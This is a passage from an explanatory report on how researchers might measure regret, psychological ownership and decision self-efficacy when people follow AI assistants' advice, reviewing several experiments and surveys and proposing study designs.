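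Researchers can reduce the outcome's influence on reported regret by asking before anyone knows the outcome. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality Was Associated with Poorer Screening Compliance*, a four-year study, measured people's regret about their choice of screening method before they had been screened. Citing decision justification theory, the paper argues that regret at this stage more likely came from self-blame over a bad decision process. It also suggests that people who feel pressure while deciding may find it harder to act as they intended, and so be more likely to regret the choice. Hanna had six weeks between resigning and moving. If she regretted her decision during that time, the firm's later performance could not be the reason. Regret can change over the following months, so researchers would still need to ask again later.

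### Regret after following advice

People who follow someone else's advice might feel less regret, because they can blame the adviser. Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah tested a version of this idea in *Kicking Yourself* (2025, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*), which reports studies with 3,200 participants. People chose between two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes. Before some of them chose, an adviser who knew no more than they did recommended the worse lottery. In four of the five studies, participants then received the lowest possible prize, 10 cents.

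Those who had received the advice felt more culpable and more in control than those who had chosen alone. Woolley and Sah attribute this to how easy it is to imagine making the better choice after going against one's own judgement. A participant who knew which lottery was better, but took the other because someone suggested it, could easily picture herself ignoring the suggestion. The effect occurred whether or not people had asked for the advice, but not when they rejected a poor suggestion or followed one that matched their own view. People comparing the options side by side instead expected to feel less culpable if they followed someone else's suggestion.

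These results apply to only some versions of Hanna's story. If she already wanted to leave and the assistant agreed, she did not go against her judgement, and the experiments give no reason to expect extra self-blame. If she had meant to stay near her sister and the assistant talked her out of it, she might well blame herself later. In Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame*, Sah suggests that the effect could extend to major choices such as a career. That is plausible, but the experiments involved small prizes and had an obviously better option, which Hanna's decision lacks. Their adviser also had no special knowledge, whereas many people believe an AI assistant knows more than they do.

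There is also no good evidence that handing a decision over reliably reduces regret. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (2023), a meta-analysis of 59 effects from 13 papers, covers five ways of avoiding a decision, including delegating it, postponing it and keeping things as they are. Overall, avoiding a decision was linked to slightly less regret, but the difference was not statistically significant (Hedges' g, which is similar to d, was −0.23, with p = 0.063). Only keeping things as they are reliably reduced regret (g = −0.45), and the result for delegation was unclear. When avoiding a decision had previously turned out badly, people who avoided it again felt more regret. Someone who took a bad job on an assistant's advice and then let it choose the next one might therefore feel more regret if that job also turned out badly.

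In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska compared AI advice with human advice. Their 212 participants, mostly young adults in Poland, imagined buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. Half read that an AI algorithm had advised them, and half that a human expert had. In each half, some participants read that they had followed the advice and others that they had rejected it, and every story ended badly. In the ticket story, for example, the advice was to postpone buying. Participants in the "followed" group read that the price then rose from 542 to 778 złoty, while those in the "rejected" group read that they had bought at 778 and the price then fell to 542.

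Average regret was around 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 in all four groups. Neither the source of the advice (p = 0.967) nor whether people had followed it (p = 0.707) had a significant overall effect, but the interaction between the two was barely significant (p = 0.049). People who had followed the advice reported slightly more regret when the advice came from the algorithm than from the expert (4.10 compared with 3.96). People who had rejected it reported slightly more when it came from the expert (4.07 compared with 3.93). Neither difference was significant on its own. Stachowicz and Idzikowska had predicted more regret after following a human expert's bad advice than after following an algorithm's, but the data do not support this.

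The lack of difference is weak evidence because the measure was poor. The researchers used the Regret and Disappointment Scale from Marcatto and Ferrante's *Regret and disappointment scale* (2008), and Cronbach's alpha for its regret and disappointment scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The regret score averages two answers, one about wishing that one's choice had been different and the other about feeling responsible for what happened. Scores based on only two answers are often unreliable. But these two answers may also differ for a good reason, since a person can wish for a different choice without feeling responsible for the one they made. Averaging them hides this distinction, which is the one that matters for ownership. *The Regret Elements Scale* adds that both items are about what people think, which leaves out how bad they feel.

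The design also meant that advice turned out wrong when it was followed and right when it was rejected. Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of following the advice from the effect of its being wrong. They also point out that their algorithm made a single prediction about a price, whereas a chatbot converses with people and explains its recommendations.

Hypothetical scenarios are also limited as a measure of ownership because the participants made no decision and only read that they had followed or rejected the advice. Someone who would never have trusted an algorithm with her savings might have read that she had done so. Her answers show how she imagines feeling about a decision a researcher assigned to her, and the studies by Woolley and Sah found that people's expectations about culpability can be the reverse of what they later feel.

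### Lost ownership or accepted responsibility?

Suppose that a year later Hanna has a regret score of 75. She may have lost ownership of the decision, and now see it as something that happened to her under the influence of an assistant that made leaving sound sensible. Or she may regret it because she accepts that it was hers. People who let an adviser decide should generally have more regret than people who decide alone if only the first explanation is correct, and less if only the second is. The meta-analysis does not clearly support either prediction.

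In Woolley and Sah's experiments, participants who took the bad advice chose a lottery they would probably have turned down on their own, so the advice reduced their part in working out the decision. Yet they felt more responsible for it. This suggests that both readings can be partly true of the same person, because the first is mostly about authorship and the second is about responsibility.

Earlier versions of Hanna's story support the same conclusion. The Hanna who blamed her manager and the Hanna who considered the trouble hers to sort out might both score 75, although only the first was the author of the decision and only the second answers for it. The Hanna who was content to have let the assistant decide would score close to 0. Regret therefore indicates whether someone stands by a choice, but imperfectly, since on Christman's account a person can have some regrets about a decision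 without feeling alienated from it.

Researchers would have to ask about authorship and responsibility directly to distinguish the two readings. The copyright terms don't allow them to reword the five statements, but they can add others after them and report those answers separately. Suppose that Ravi, Ines and Paul each left a job after consulting an assistant, and each has a regret score of 60. Ravi did his own research and was unlucky. Ines wanted to stay but let the assistant persuade her to leave. Paul told the assistant to pick and feels that the result has little to do with him. They might answer five added statements as follows.

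| Added statement | Ravi | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had worked out my own reasons for the option I took | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| I went against my own judgement when I followed the assistant's advice | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| It is up to me to answer for this decision | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| The assistant is partly to blame for how this turned out | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
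| Whatever the result, I went about deciding in a sensible way | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

Paul's answers match the "it wasn't me" reading. Ravi and Ines both accept responsibility, but only Ravi was the author of his decision. Ines can accept responsibility and also put some of the blame on the assistant without contradiction because, on Frankfurt's view, two parties can each be fully responsible for the same thing. A question that made her divide 100 points of responsibility between herself and the assistant would therefore force her to understate her own. Marcatto and Ferrante's scale already has separate statements for feeling responsible and for blaming outside events. Paul agrees with the last added statement, which is about the process of deciding, because he still thinks leaving the choice to the assistant was sensible.

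These statements are only a proposal, and researchers would have to test whether people understand them as intended. Outcome bias could also affect the answers. After a bad year, Ravi might forget how much work he put in, or Paul might understate his part in the choice. It therefore makes sense to ask about authorship within days of the decision, before the result is known, and again when measuring regret.

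Researchers should also give the added statements to people who report no regret. If Paul's new job had gone well, he would probably have scored 0, as 43% of the family doctors' patients did, and the Decision Regret Scale would not have shown that he had let the assistant choose.

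## How is the feeling that a decision is "mine" measured?

Neither the Decisional Conflict Scale nor the Decision Regret Scale includes a question about whether a decision feels like one's own. Such questions come largely from research on employees, who talk about "my" project or "my" office even though the company owns both. Psychologists call this feeling psychological ownership. *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations* (Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, 2001) proposed that people can develop it towards their workplace and many of the things in it. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, defines psychological ownership as the state of feeling that something, or a piece of it, is one's own.

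People can feel that an idea or a form of words is theirs. Pierce and colleagues cite a psychologist, Isaacs, who observed in 1933 that young children regarded nursery rhymes as theirs if they had heard them first, and thought nobody else had a right to sing them without permission. People can evidently feel strongly and sincerely that they own something they played no part in producing. Hanna could feel this way about a plan that the assistant gave her, so a questionnaire about the feeling may reveal little about authorship.

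### How a decision comes to feel like one's own

The theory separates why people want to feel ownership from how they come to feel it. *The State of Psychological Ownership*, a later paper by the same three researchers, identifies the motives as having an effect on one's surroundings, expressing one's identity, and having a place to dwell. People come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, investing themselves in it, and getting to know it intimately.

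Hanna controlled the conversation in an obvious sense. She chose what to tell the assistant, and she could have closed the window or asked for arguments against leaving. She had less control over which considerations came up, and none over those the assistant left out.

How much she invested in the decision depends on the version of the story. She put in time, worry and a good deal of thought if she compared the jobs for three weeks, but very little if she took the recommendation the same evening. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, liken this route to ownership to the "IKEA effect", in which people value a product more because they assembled it, whatever its quality.

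She would gain intimate knowledge by reading the contract, meeting the people she would work with and asking herself why the council job bores her. If she only reads five good reasons on a screen, she will know the conclusion and the case for it, but may not know which reason matters most to her.

All three routes can still lead to a feeling of ownership after the decision. By spring Hanna has packed up a flat and learnt a new job. She has invested a lot in the move and knows it well, so it may feel like hers even if the assistant chose it. To learn how the advice affected her feeling of ownership, researchers therefore need to measure that feeling before she moves.

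A strong feeling of ownership also has drawbacks. Pierce and colleagues compare a manager who feels the organisation is hers, and so won't share information or authority, to a child who won't share toys. They also cite a 1992 study by Beggan, in which people rated objects more favourably when they owned them. If decisions work the same way, Hanna may think better of the new job just because it feels like her choice, and may be slower to listen when her sister points out its problems.

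### What the questions ask

Two experiments from 2026 used different questions about ownership. Chi and colleagues had some people write personal goals and gave others goals written by a large language model. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, had people prepare for a negotiation with or without AI, and asked separately about ownership and "decision agency", the sense of controlling how the work proceeds. Participants rated every item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), except for one that used a slider from 0 to 100.

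| Measure | Item | What the item is about |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (Chi and colleagues) | "I feel a very high degree of personal ownership for these goals" | The feeling of "mine" |
| | "I feel like these are my goals" | The feeling of "mine" |
| | "I feel a strong sense of personal connection to the goals listed above" | Attachment |
| | "It is difficult for me to think of these goals as being mine" (reversed) | The feeling of "mine" |
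| Perceived authorship (Chi and colleagues) | "To what extent do you feel YOU authored these goals?" (slider) | Authorship |
| Ownership (Ma and colleagues) | "The preparation I produced felt like my own work" | Authorship |
| | "I felt responsible for the content of the preparation I produced" | Responsibility |
| | "The final preparation reflected my own reasoning" | Authorship |
| Decision agency (Ma and colleagues) | "I had control over how I prepared my negotiation answers" | Control over the process |
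| | "I could decide what information or suggestions to use, revise, or ignore" | Control over the process |
| | "The system constrained me in ways that limited my control over the preparation" (reversed) | Control over the process |

The two ownership scales measure different things. Chi and colleagues adapted their four items from Pierce and colleagues, and all four are about the feeling of ownership, regardless of its source. A child who feels that a nursery rhyme is theirs could agree with every item without having written the rhyme. Two of the three items in the negotiation study are about who did the thinking, and the third is about responsibility.

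Averaging those three answers can hide as much as the total for decisional conflict does. Ines, who was talked into leaving but accepts responsibility, might answer 2, 7 and 2. Someone lukewarm about everything might answer 4, 4 and 3 and have the same average, 3.67. The phrase "the preparation I produced" also assumes that the respondent produced it, much as the instructions for the regret scale assume that the respondent made the decision. Paul, who told the assistant to pick, could not answer the question without rejecting that assumption.

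The slider measures only authorship, but it reduces the whole process to one number. Julie Neis moved to Uzès after ChatGPT suggested it. She might set the slider to 80 because the wish to move and the criteria were hers, or to 20 because ChatGPT came up with the town. Separate sliders for the wish to change something, the criteria, the list of options and the final choice would show which parts of the decision felt like hers.

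None of the 11 items is clearly about endorsement, so a person who wished she had never adopted a goal could still score high on most of them. The agency items cover control, which is one of the three routes to ownership. People who feel in control should tend to feel ownership, but if the theory is right, they could still lack it because they put little of themselves into the result or did not know it well.

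### Feeling in control without feeling ownership

The negotiation study found this pattern. Ma and colleagues recruited adults online, about half with no negotiating experience, to represent a fictitious aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. The militia member who controlled access to the camp wanted his guards to run the distribution and wanted rations for militia families, while the organisation insisted on choosing who received food and on using independently vetted workers.

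Participants had 15 minutes to prepare from 15 documents totaling almost 7,000 words. Some of the documents contained conflicting or incomplete claims. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the task. One group had only the documents and a notepad. A second also had a chatbot that could answer questions about the case. A third had the chatbot and a finished AI analysis under standard headings, such as what each side wanted and where they agreed. The fourth had the chatbot and the same headings, initially empty, which an AI filled in during the conversation. After the first conversation, these participants could accept or reject changes to existing entries.

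The documents then disappeared, and participants spent up to 17 minutes answering questions about the case using their notes, chats and any analysis. Two experienced negotiators had listed the points a well-prepared person would make, and an AI model scored the answers against that list. Ma and colleagues had checked the model's scoring against the negotiators' own. Participants rated agency and ownership at the end.

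| What participants had | Number of people | Points covered (%) | Decision agency (1 to 7) | Ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and notepad | 181 | 26.5 | 5.04 | 5.91 |
| Chatbot as well | 260 | 28.8 | 5.11 | 5.52 |
| Chatbot and finished analysis | 206 | 29.8 | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| Chatbot and analysis built up in conversation | 153 | 33.0 | 5.11 | 5.10 |

Ownership was lower in the three AI groups combined than in the group without AI (Hedges' g = −0.42, p < .001). It was also lower in the two groups with an analysis than in the group with only a chatbot (g = −0.23, p = .015). The two analysis groups did not differ detectably in ownership or in the number of points they covered. Agency was almost identical in all four groups. The study had 800 people, so it would almost certainly have detected a fall in agency as large as the fall in ownership.

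Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the division of labour. People in the fourth group steered the work by choosing which questions to pursue, but the AI wrote much of the text under the headings. Hanna's evening with the assistant was similar, since she asked the questions and the assistant supplied most of the considerations.

The agency scores may also have stayed level because no version of the task took much control away. Every participant could ignore the AI, and many did, including the 37% of the third group who never wrote to the chatbot. All four groups had the same time limit and were blocked from copying and pasting, which could have led people in any group to agree that the system constrained them. The item about using or ignoring suggestions also fits the notepad group poorly, because that group received no suggestions. The study shows that people can feel in control while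 feeling less ownership, but it doesn't show that the agency items would detect a real loss of control.

The averages may understate the chatbot's effect on ownership, because 18% of the group with only a chatbot never used it and so did much the same task as the notepad group. But only 800 of the 1,712 people who entered the study completed it and met the inclusion criteria, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 55% across the four groups. The people who stayed may have reacted to the AI differently from those who left.

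Even the lowest ownership average, 5.10, is well above the middle of the scale, so most of these participants probably felt that the preparation was more or less theirs. But they were playing a role that came with the organisation's aims and limits, so they never had to work out what they wanted. Hanna had to work that out for herself, and doing so may matter more to ownership than writing the analysis.

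### Ownership, autonomy and fit

Self-determination theory has its own measures, which are easy to confuse with measures of ownership. One measures autonomy satisfaction, or how fully a person's need to act willingly rather than under pressure is met. Another measures self-concordance, a concept from a 1999 paper by Sheldon and Elliot. Chi and colleagues describe it as the degree to which a goal expresses a person's lasting interests and values.

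Ownership, autonomy and self-concordance can each be high while the other two are low. Suppose Hanna's father expects her to become a manager. She spends a month comparing courses, then draws up a plan and writes the application herself. The plan feels like hers because she built every part of it, but she is acting mostly to avoid disappointing him, and managing people has never interested her. Her ownership is high, but her autonomy and self-concordance are low.

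Or suppose she needs any job for the summer and lets the assistant pick one of two warehouses. Nobody is pressuring her and she is happy to go along with the result, so her autonomy is high. But the choice doesn't feel like hers, and warehouse work has nothing to do with her lasting interests.

In a third case, the council closes the payroll office. Hanna's sister, worried about money, fills in the software firm's application form and nags Hanna until she signs it. Hanna has wanted to do this work since school, so the new job is high in self-concordance. But she felt pushed into it and thinks of the move as her sister's doing.

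Autonomy is closer to the philosophers' idea of endorsement than self-concordance is, because it includes standing behind what one does. Self-concordance is about whether the choice suits the person. An assistant with access to years of Hanna's messages might recommend a job that suits her extremely well, and she would then score high on self-concordance no matter who made the choice.

Chi and colleagues expect ownership to come first, so that people who have formulated a goal themselves are more likely to feel that they are acting willingly and that the goal fits their values. The reverse is also plausible, since Hanna may come to feel that a job is hers because it suits her. The wording of the questions can also make the difference unclear. One item in the goal-writing experiment, "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want", sounds like a measure of self-concordance, but Chi and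 colleagues used it to measure importance.

### Adapting the scales to personal decisions

Researchers developed the older ownership scales for workplaces. In *Psychological ownership and feelings of possession*, Van Dyne and Pierce used three field samples to study how employees' feelings of ownership towards their organisation relate to their attitudes and behaviour at work. *Psychological ownership* describes a South African questionnaire that began with 69 questions covering seven aspects of the feeling. After 713 employees answered them, the researchers found that a version with 35 questions covering four aspects was suitable.

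Another paper called *Psychological Ownership* divides the feeling into self-efficacy, accountability, belongingness and self-identity. Accountability would apply quite well to a decision like Hanna's, but it is hard to see how she could belong to a decision. Psychologists commonly measure self-efficacy separately, and a scale that included it could give Hanna a high ownership score partly because she is confident.

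Nobody appears to have validated any of these scales for decisions about jobs, relationships or moves. The items from the goal-writing experiment come closest, because personal goals are about the respondent's own life. But the items refer to three written goals, while a decision is also a choice between options, including some the person may never have considered.

Medical researchers ask about this more directly. *The development and evaluation of a five-language multi-perspective standardised measure* describes a questionnaire for patients and clinicians that measures involvement in a decision separately from satisfaction with it. The involvement question is about who made the final decision, and the possible answers include the patient deciding alone, the patient deciding after seriously considering the clinician's opinion, and the two sharing responsibility. The clinician answers a matching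 version, so researchers can see where the two accounts differ.

This question would be less informative about AI advice. An assistant cannot resign for Hanna, so nearly everyone who takes its advice literally makes the final decision. Hanna would probably say that she decided after seriously considering its opinion, whether she had spent three weeks or ten minutes on the choice. It would be better to ask who worked out the reasons.

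Before using an ownership scale for personal decisions, researchers would have to show that it measures something distinct from satisfaction and decisional conflict. They could ask several hundred people who had recently taken AI advice to answer the ownership items, a few questions about how much they liked the conversation, and the 16 statements about decisional conflict. Factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, would show whether the ownership items form their own group. Some overlap is likely because people tend to like what they own. But if ownership and satisfaction scores correlated at 0.9, they would share 81% of their variance (0.9 squared), and the ownership scale would add little. Reversed items need particular care because people often answer them differently from other items, whatever the topic.

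Researchers would also have to check that scores are stable on a retest. The retest is hard to time, because the feeling itself may change once someone starts living with the result of the decision. Hanna could answer two days after resigning and again a week later, well before she moves, and say whether anything had happened in between to change her mind. The retest also has to compare each person's two scores, because group averages can stay the same while individual scores move in opposite directions. Chi and colleagues repeated their ownership items after two weeks, but they compared group averages.

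The hardest requirement to meet is that the scores reflect who actually decided. The goal-writing experiment is encouraging, since people who received AI-written goals scored far lower than people who wrote their own, on the ownership scale (d = 1.38) and on the slider (d = 2.53). But those people had just retyped the AI's goals word for word, so it was obvious to them who had written the goals. In a conversation like Hanna's, the user's ideas and the assistant's are much harder to tell apart.

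For a stricter test, researchers would recruit people who already face a decision and record what they are inclined to do. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to an assistant that only asks questions, one that lists considerations, or one that recommends an option. Within each group, half would get a warm, complimentary assistant and half a plain one. Ownership scores should depend on how much of the deciding the assistant did. If scores were also higher with the warm assistant, the scale would be measuring satisfaction as well.

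However, assigning a participant to an assistant does not establish who made the decision. One person might receive a recommendation and then spend two weeks testing it against her own reasons, while another might answer the assistant's questions without much thought and do whatever her brother suggests. Much of this would happen outside the chat, so participants would also need to keep a short diary of when they thought about the decision and who they discussed it with.

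## Does advice leave people more able to decide for themselves?

Hanna's contract with the software firm lasts a year, so she will soon have to decide about her job again. Her evening with the assistant may have shown her how to compare two jobs, or it may only have taught her to ask the assistant. Psychologists would first measure how confident she is that she can make such a decision. In 1977 Albert Bandura introduced the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that they can do what a particular result requires. This is different from expecting the result to be good, since Hanna may be sure that she can choose sensibly between two jobs and still expect both to bore her.

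Bandura thought self-efficacy came from succeeding at things, seeing similar people succeed, hearing encouragement, and noticing one's own physical and emotional state. He considered success the strongest source, but argued that it does less for people who credit it to outside help. When he and his colleagues treated people with snake phobias, a therapist helped them handle a snake and then withdrew so they could handle it alone. An assistant offers plenty of encouragement, and if the new job goes well, Hanna will also have had a success. But that success may do little for her confidence if she credits the assistant.

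### Three scales, from one decision to life in general

A person can be very confident about one task and not at all about another. Bandura therefore wanted questionnaires to name the task, and doubted that a general measure could predict much about a particular task. Three well-known scales differ mainly in how general they are.

| Scale | Scoring | Examples of what people rate | What it could show about Hanna |
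|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Self-Efficacy Scale (O'Connor, 1995) | 11 statements from 0 to 4; the mean times 25 gives 0 to 100 | Getting the facts about each option, asking for advice, handling unwanted pressure, delaying the decision if they need more time | Whether she feels able to take part in an informed choice |
| Career Decision Self-Efficacy Scale, short form (Betz, Klein and Taylor, 1996) | 25 statements, now usually from 1 to 5, in five groups of five | Working out their ideal job, finding out about occupations, preparing a CV | Whether she feels able to choose and pursue a career |
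| New General Self-Efficacy Scale (Chen, Gully and Eden, 2001) | 8 statements from 1 to 5, averaged | Achieving most of their goals, performing well when things are tough | Whether she expects to cope with tasks of most kinds |

O'Connor's scale comes closest to measuring whether Hanna can decide for herself, although its wording is medical. The career scale suits decisions about jobs but not relationships, and some of its statements are about choosing a degree subject because it was developed with college students. Chen, Gully and Eden regard general self-efficacy as fairly stable, so one evening's advice should hardly change it. If it did rise by the next morning, Hanna's good mood would be a more likely explanation than any new ability.

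### What researchers use the score for

Chi and colleagues' goal-writing experiment used self-efficacy as a predictor of whom advice affects most. There is little evidence that people who doubt themselves rely more on an assistant. Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026), in *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, studied 549 professionals in the United Kingdom who set a budget, received input from an AI and could then revise their figure. They measured creative self-efficacy, the belief that one can come up with creative ideas and solutions. About 28% revised the budget, and creative self-efficacy on its own did not predict who did (p = 0.234).

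Self-efficacy interacted with mindfulness, the tendency to pay attention to the present moment (p = 0.034). But when the researchers split the participants into lower and higher self-efficacy halves, mindfulness had no significant effect in either. Self-efficacy scores ranged only from 3 to 5, so the lower half may have included few people who seriously doubted themselves. The study also counted any revision, including one away from the AI's recommendation, so we can't tell from it who followed the advice.

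Researchers also use self-efficacy as an outcome, measuring it before and after the advice and comparing the change with that of people who received none. If they measure it only afterwards, they cannot tell whether a confident person was already confident before the advice.

The third use concerns carrying out the choice. Hanna might be certain that she has picked the right job but doubt that she can face her manager, find a flat and learn the work. That doubt could explain why someone never acts on a decision, but it is weak evidence of whether they can make one. The career scale combines deciding with acting, because it covers preparing a CV and handling interviews as well as choosing an occupation. Someone whose assistant had written her a good CV could score higher without being any better at working out what she wants.

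### With the assistant and without it

None of the three scales separates confidence in deciding with help from confidence in deciding alone. The two may differ, just as a driver can be sure of finding an address with satellite navigation but unsure of finding it without. O'Connor's scale even includes confidence in asking for advice, which is reasonable in a clinic, where patients have to get information from somebody. Suppose Hanna's answers to the three statements about getting facts rise from 1 to 4 because she now knows that the assistant can look things up. Her total rises by about 20 points (9 ÷ 11 × 25), although she may be no better at finding facts herself.

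Adding two statements, each rated from 0 to 100, would help: "I can make a decision like this with the assistant" and "I can make a decision like this without it". If Hanna gave 60 and 55 before the conversation and 85 and 40 after it, she would have become more confident about deciding with the assistant and less confident about deciding without it. Her rating of a single statement about making decisions "like this" might have risen, fallen or stayed the same, depending on whether she imagined having the assistant.

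The second statement matters even though Hanna will nearly always have her phone with her. Autonomy does not require acting without help, and nobody thinks less of an accountant who would be lost without a spreadsheet. But an assistant, unlike a spreadsheet, can tell its user what to want. Hanna also needs some ability of her own to notice when the assistant has left something out or misjudged what matters to her. Without that ability, she has to take its bad advice along with its good advice.

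### Confidence when the AI is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people notice bad advice from a chatbot, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 359 people to solve puzzles alone or with an optional chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with the chatbot opened it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting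 the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of constructing one's own.

| | Correct answers (%) | Confidence in answers overall (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| Chatbot available, correct on this puzzle | 71.0 | 77.0 (all puzzles together) |
| Chatbot available, wrong on this puzzle | 31.5 | |

People with the chatbot were 11.7 points more confident than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.54). Some of this extra confidence was justified, since the chatbot was wrong on only about half of the puzzles and its users got slightly more right on average (roughly 51%). But their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. The estimate was a drop of 1.1 points for each wrong answer, with a confidence interval from a drop of 2.9 to a rise of 0.6, so people may have been a little sensitive to the errors.

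The third experiment, with 450 people, measured confidence after every puzzle. Confidence averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 on one randomly placed puzzle without it. It did not differ between puzzles on which the chatbot was right and those on which it was wrong (p = 0.682), but people were still more likely to be right when they felt surer. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Hanna will not get such feedback, because even if she learns how the new job turns out, she cannot learn how the council job would have turned out.

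These ratings measure people's confidence in their answers, not in their own ability. Someone can be very confident in an answer because the chatbot supplied it and still think she is bad at puzzles. The experiments therefore do not show that AI raises self-efficacy. They do show that confidence after AI advice is poor evidence of good thinking, at least on short puzzles with one right answer. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar finding from another study, in which people using ChatGPT did better on logic tests than people working alone but consistently overestimated how well they had done.

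Results may differ once the AI is taken away. Penn State reported on a study of people who completed writing tasks by copying and pasting AI responses. When they went back to writing without AI, their satisfaction with their work fell by 21%. Satisfaction is not self-efficacy either, but researchers would have missed the fall if they had stopped measuring while people still had the AI.

### Surveys, a retraction and a thesis

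Survey results tend to be less encouraging than those of the puzzle experiments. In *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn*, Petrova (2026) reports on a survey in which students who relied on AI answers without reflecting on them had less academic self-confidence. This may not be evidence of harm, since students who already doubted themselves may have turned to AI for that reason. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, found that those with more confidence in the AI put less effort into critical thinking. Confidence in an assistant and confidence in oneself can rise or fall separately, so researchers need to measure both.

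A larger study that appeared to address self-belief directly has been retracted. Its sole author, Sarah Baldeo, studied 1,923 adults who had done work-like tasks with AI. *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, a journal of the American Psychological Association, published the paper in April 2026. The association issued a press release about it, and *Time* covered it. Critics then questioned the study's design, data analysis and ethics approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*. Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reported in September 2026 that the journal had retracted the paper because Baldeo refused to share the data with the editors.

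Baldeo's firm, ID Quotient Advisory Group, had announced a revised version in July in *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026). This version has the same number of participants and covers perceived authorship and confidence in one's own reasoning, both of which bear on decision ownership. The firm says that participants' consent and Canadian research-ethics rules restrict outside reanalysis of the records. The results should not count as evidence here until others can check them, although privacy is a real concern with chat records and refusing to share data does not prove the results false.

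Francis Xavier's doctoral thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Human Factor in AI Integration* (2025), followed people over repeated use. It combines three studies with 1,456 participants in total, and the third is the budget study described above. In the thesis, "CSE" stands for creative self-efficacy, not confidence in making career or other decisions. "Autonomy" means job autonomy, the control and discretion people feel they have over their work, which is narrower than autonomy in self-determination theory.

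In the first study, 480 professionals in the United Kingdom and Mexico allocated a budget once alone and once with AI support. They reported more job autonomy after using the AI. Their creative self-efficacy did not change overall, but it fell among men and improved more among Mexican than British participants. In the second study, 427 participants alternated between tasks with and without AI and answered the questions on Day 1 and Day 3.

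The thesis gives two incompatible accounts of how autonomy changed in that second study. Its abstract and discussion describe an initial dip, then a recovery as people got used to the AI. Its summary of the study reports only a significant decline that continued as participants went on, and a table comparing the three studies also mentions only a decline. The recovery is therefore not a reliable finding. It is also unclear whether AI caused the decline, because everyone alternated between the two kinds of task, and two days of budget exercises might have made participants feel less autonomous anyway.

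The account of the third study also changed between the thesis and the journal article. The thesis says that mindful people with low creative self-efficacy were the most likely to follow the AI's recommendations, but Francis Xavier and colleagues do not make that claim in the article.

### Testing people on their own

Of these studies, the first puzzle experiment supports the clearest causal claim, because chance determined who had the chatbot. Having it available made people more confident in their answers. But people chose when to open the chat, so comparing those who opened it often with those who rarely did would not fairly test its effect. Similarly, if less confident people respond more strongly to an assistant, researchers cannot say that low confidence is the reason, because they did not randomly assign people's confidence levels.

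To find out whether advice leaves people more able to decide for themselves, researchers would have to randomise the advice and later withdraw it. They could recruit people who face several decisions over a few months and give each person an assistant that recommends an option, one that only asks questions, or no assistant. Everyone would rate how confident they feel about deciding with and without an assistant, both at the start and at the end. They would then work through a new decision alone.

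The last step is necessary because confidence can change when ability doesn't. Suppose confidence in deciding alone rises from 50 to 70 in both assistant groups, but only the people whose assistant asked questions do better on the unaided decision. Confidence might also fall while ability improves, just as good deliberation can raise decisional conflict.

An unaided decision is harder to score than a puzzle because there may be no correct choice. Raters could instead score how the person reached the decision, without knowing which group that person was in. For example, a case might describe a friend's job offer but omit how much notice the employer must give. Raters could record whether the person asked about the notice period, thought of options the case didn't mention, and gave reasons that fitted the friend's stated priorities. People could also predict their own scores, which would show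 whether their confidence was accurate.

A friend's dilemma cannot test whether people know what they want, so researchers should also follow a real decision. When Hanna's contract comes up for renewal, they could ask her to write down her options, her preference and her reasons before she opens the assistant. She could still consult it afterwards, but the researchers would have a record of what she had worked out alone.

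## What happens to ownership when an AI puts the choice into words?

An AI assistant can recommend an option and also write out the user's plan in the first person. Suppose Hanna had described her year at the council, and the assistant had offered her this sentence to adopt: "By 30 June I will leave payroll and start a job in which I learn something new every month." She might never have put the plan so clearly herself, or chosen it at all.

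Chi and colleagues tested whether people own goals that an AI writes for them. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions before collecting data. Early in 2026 they recruited 470 adults in the United States who had not made any New Year's resolutions, so that participants would have to set goals rather than recall them. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and what had felt frustrating.

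Participants were then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group read a short definition of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three SMART goals based on each person's reflection, and the person had to retype them word for word. Both groups then rated the goals.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Retyped the AI's goals | Effect size d |
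|---|---|---|---|
| Goal quality (1 to 5, scored by an AI model) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 (AI higher) |
| Perceived authorship (0 to 100) | 94.9 | 35.8 | 2.53 (own higher) |
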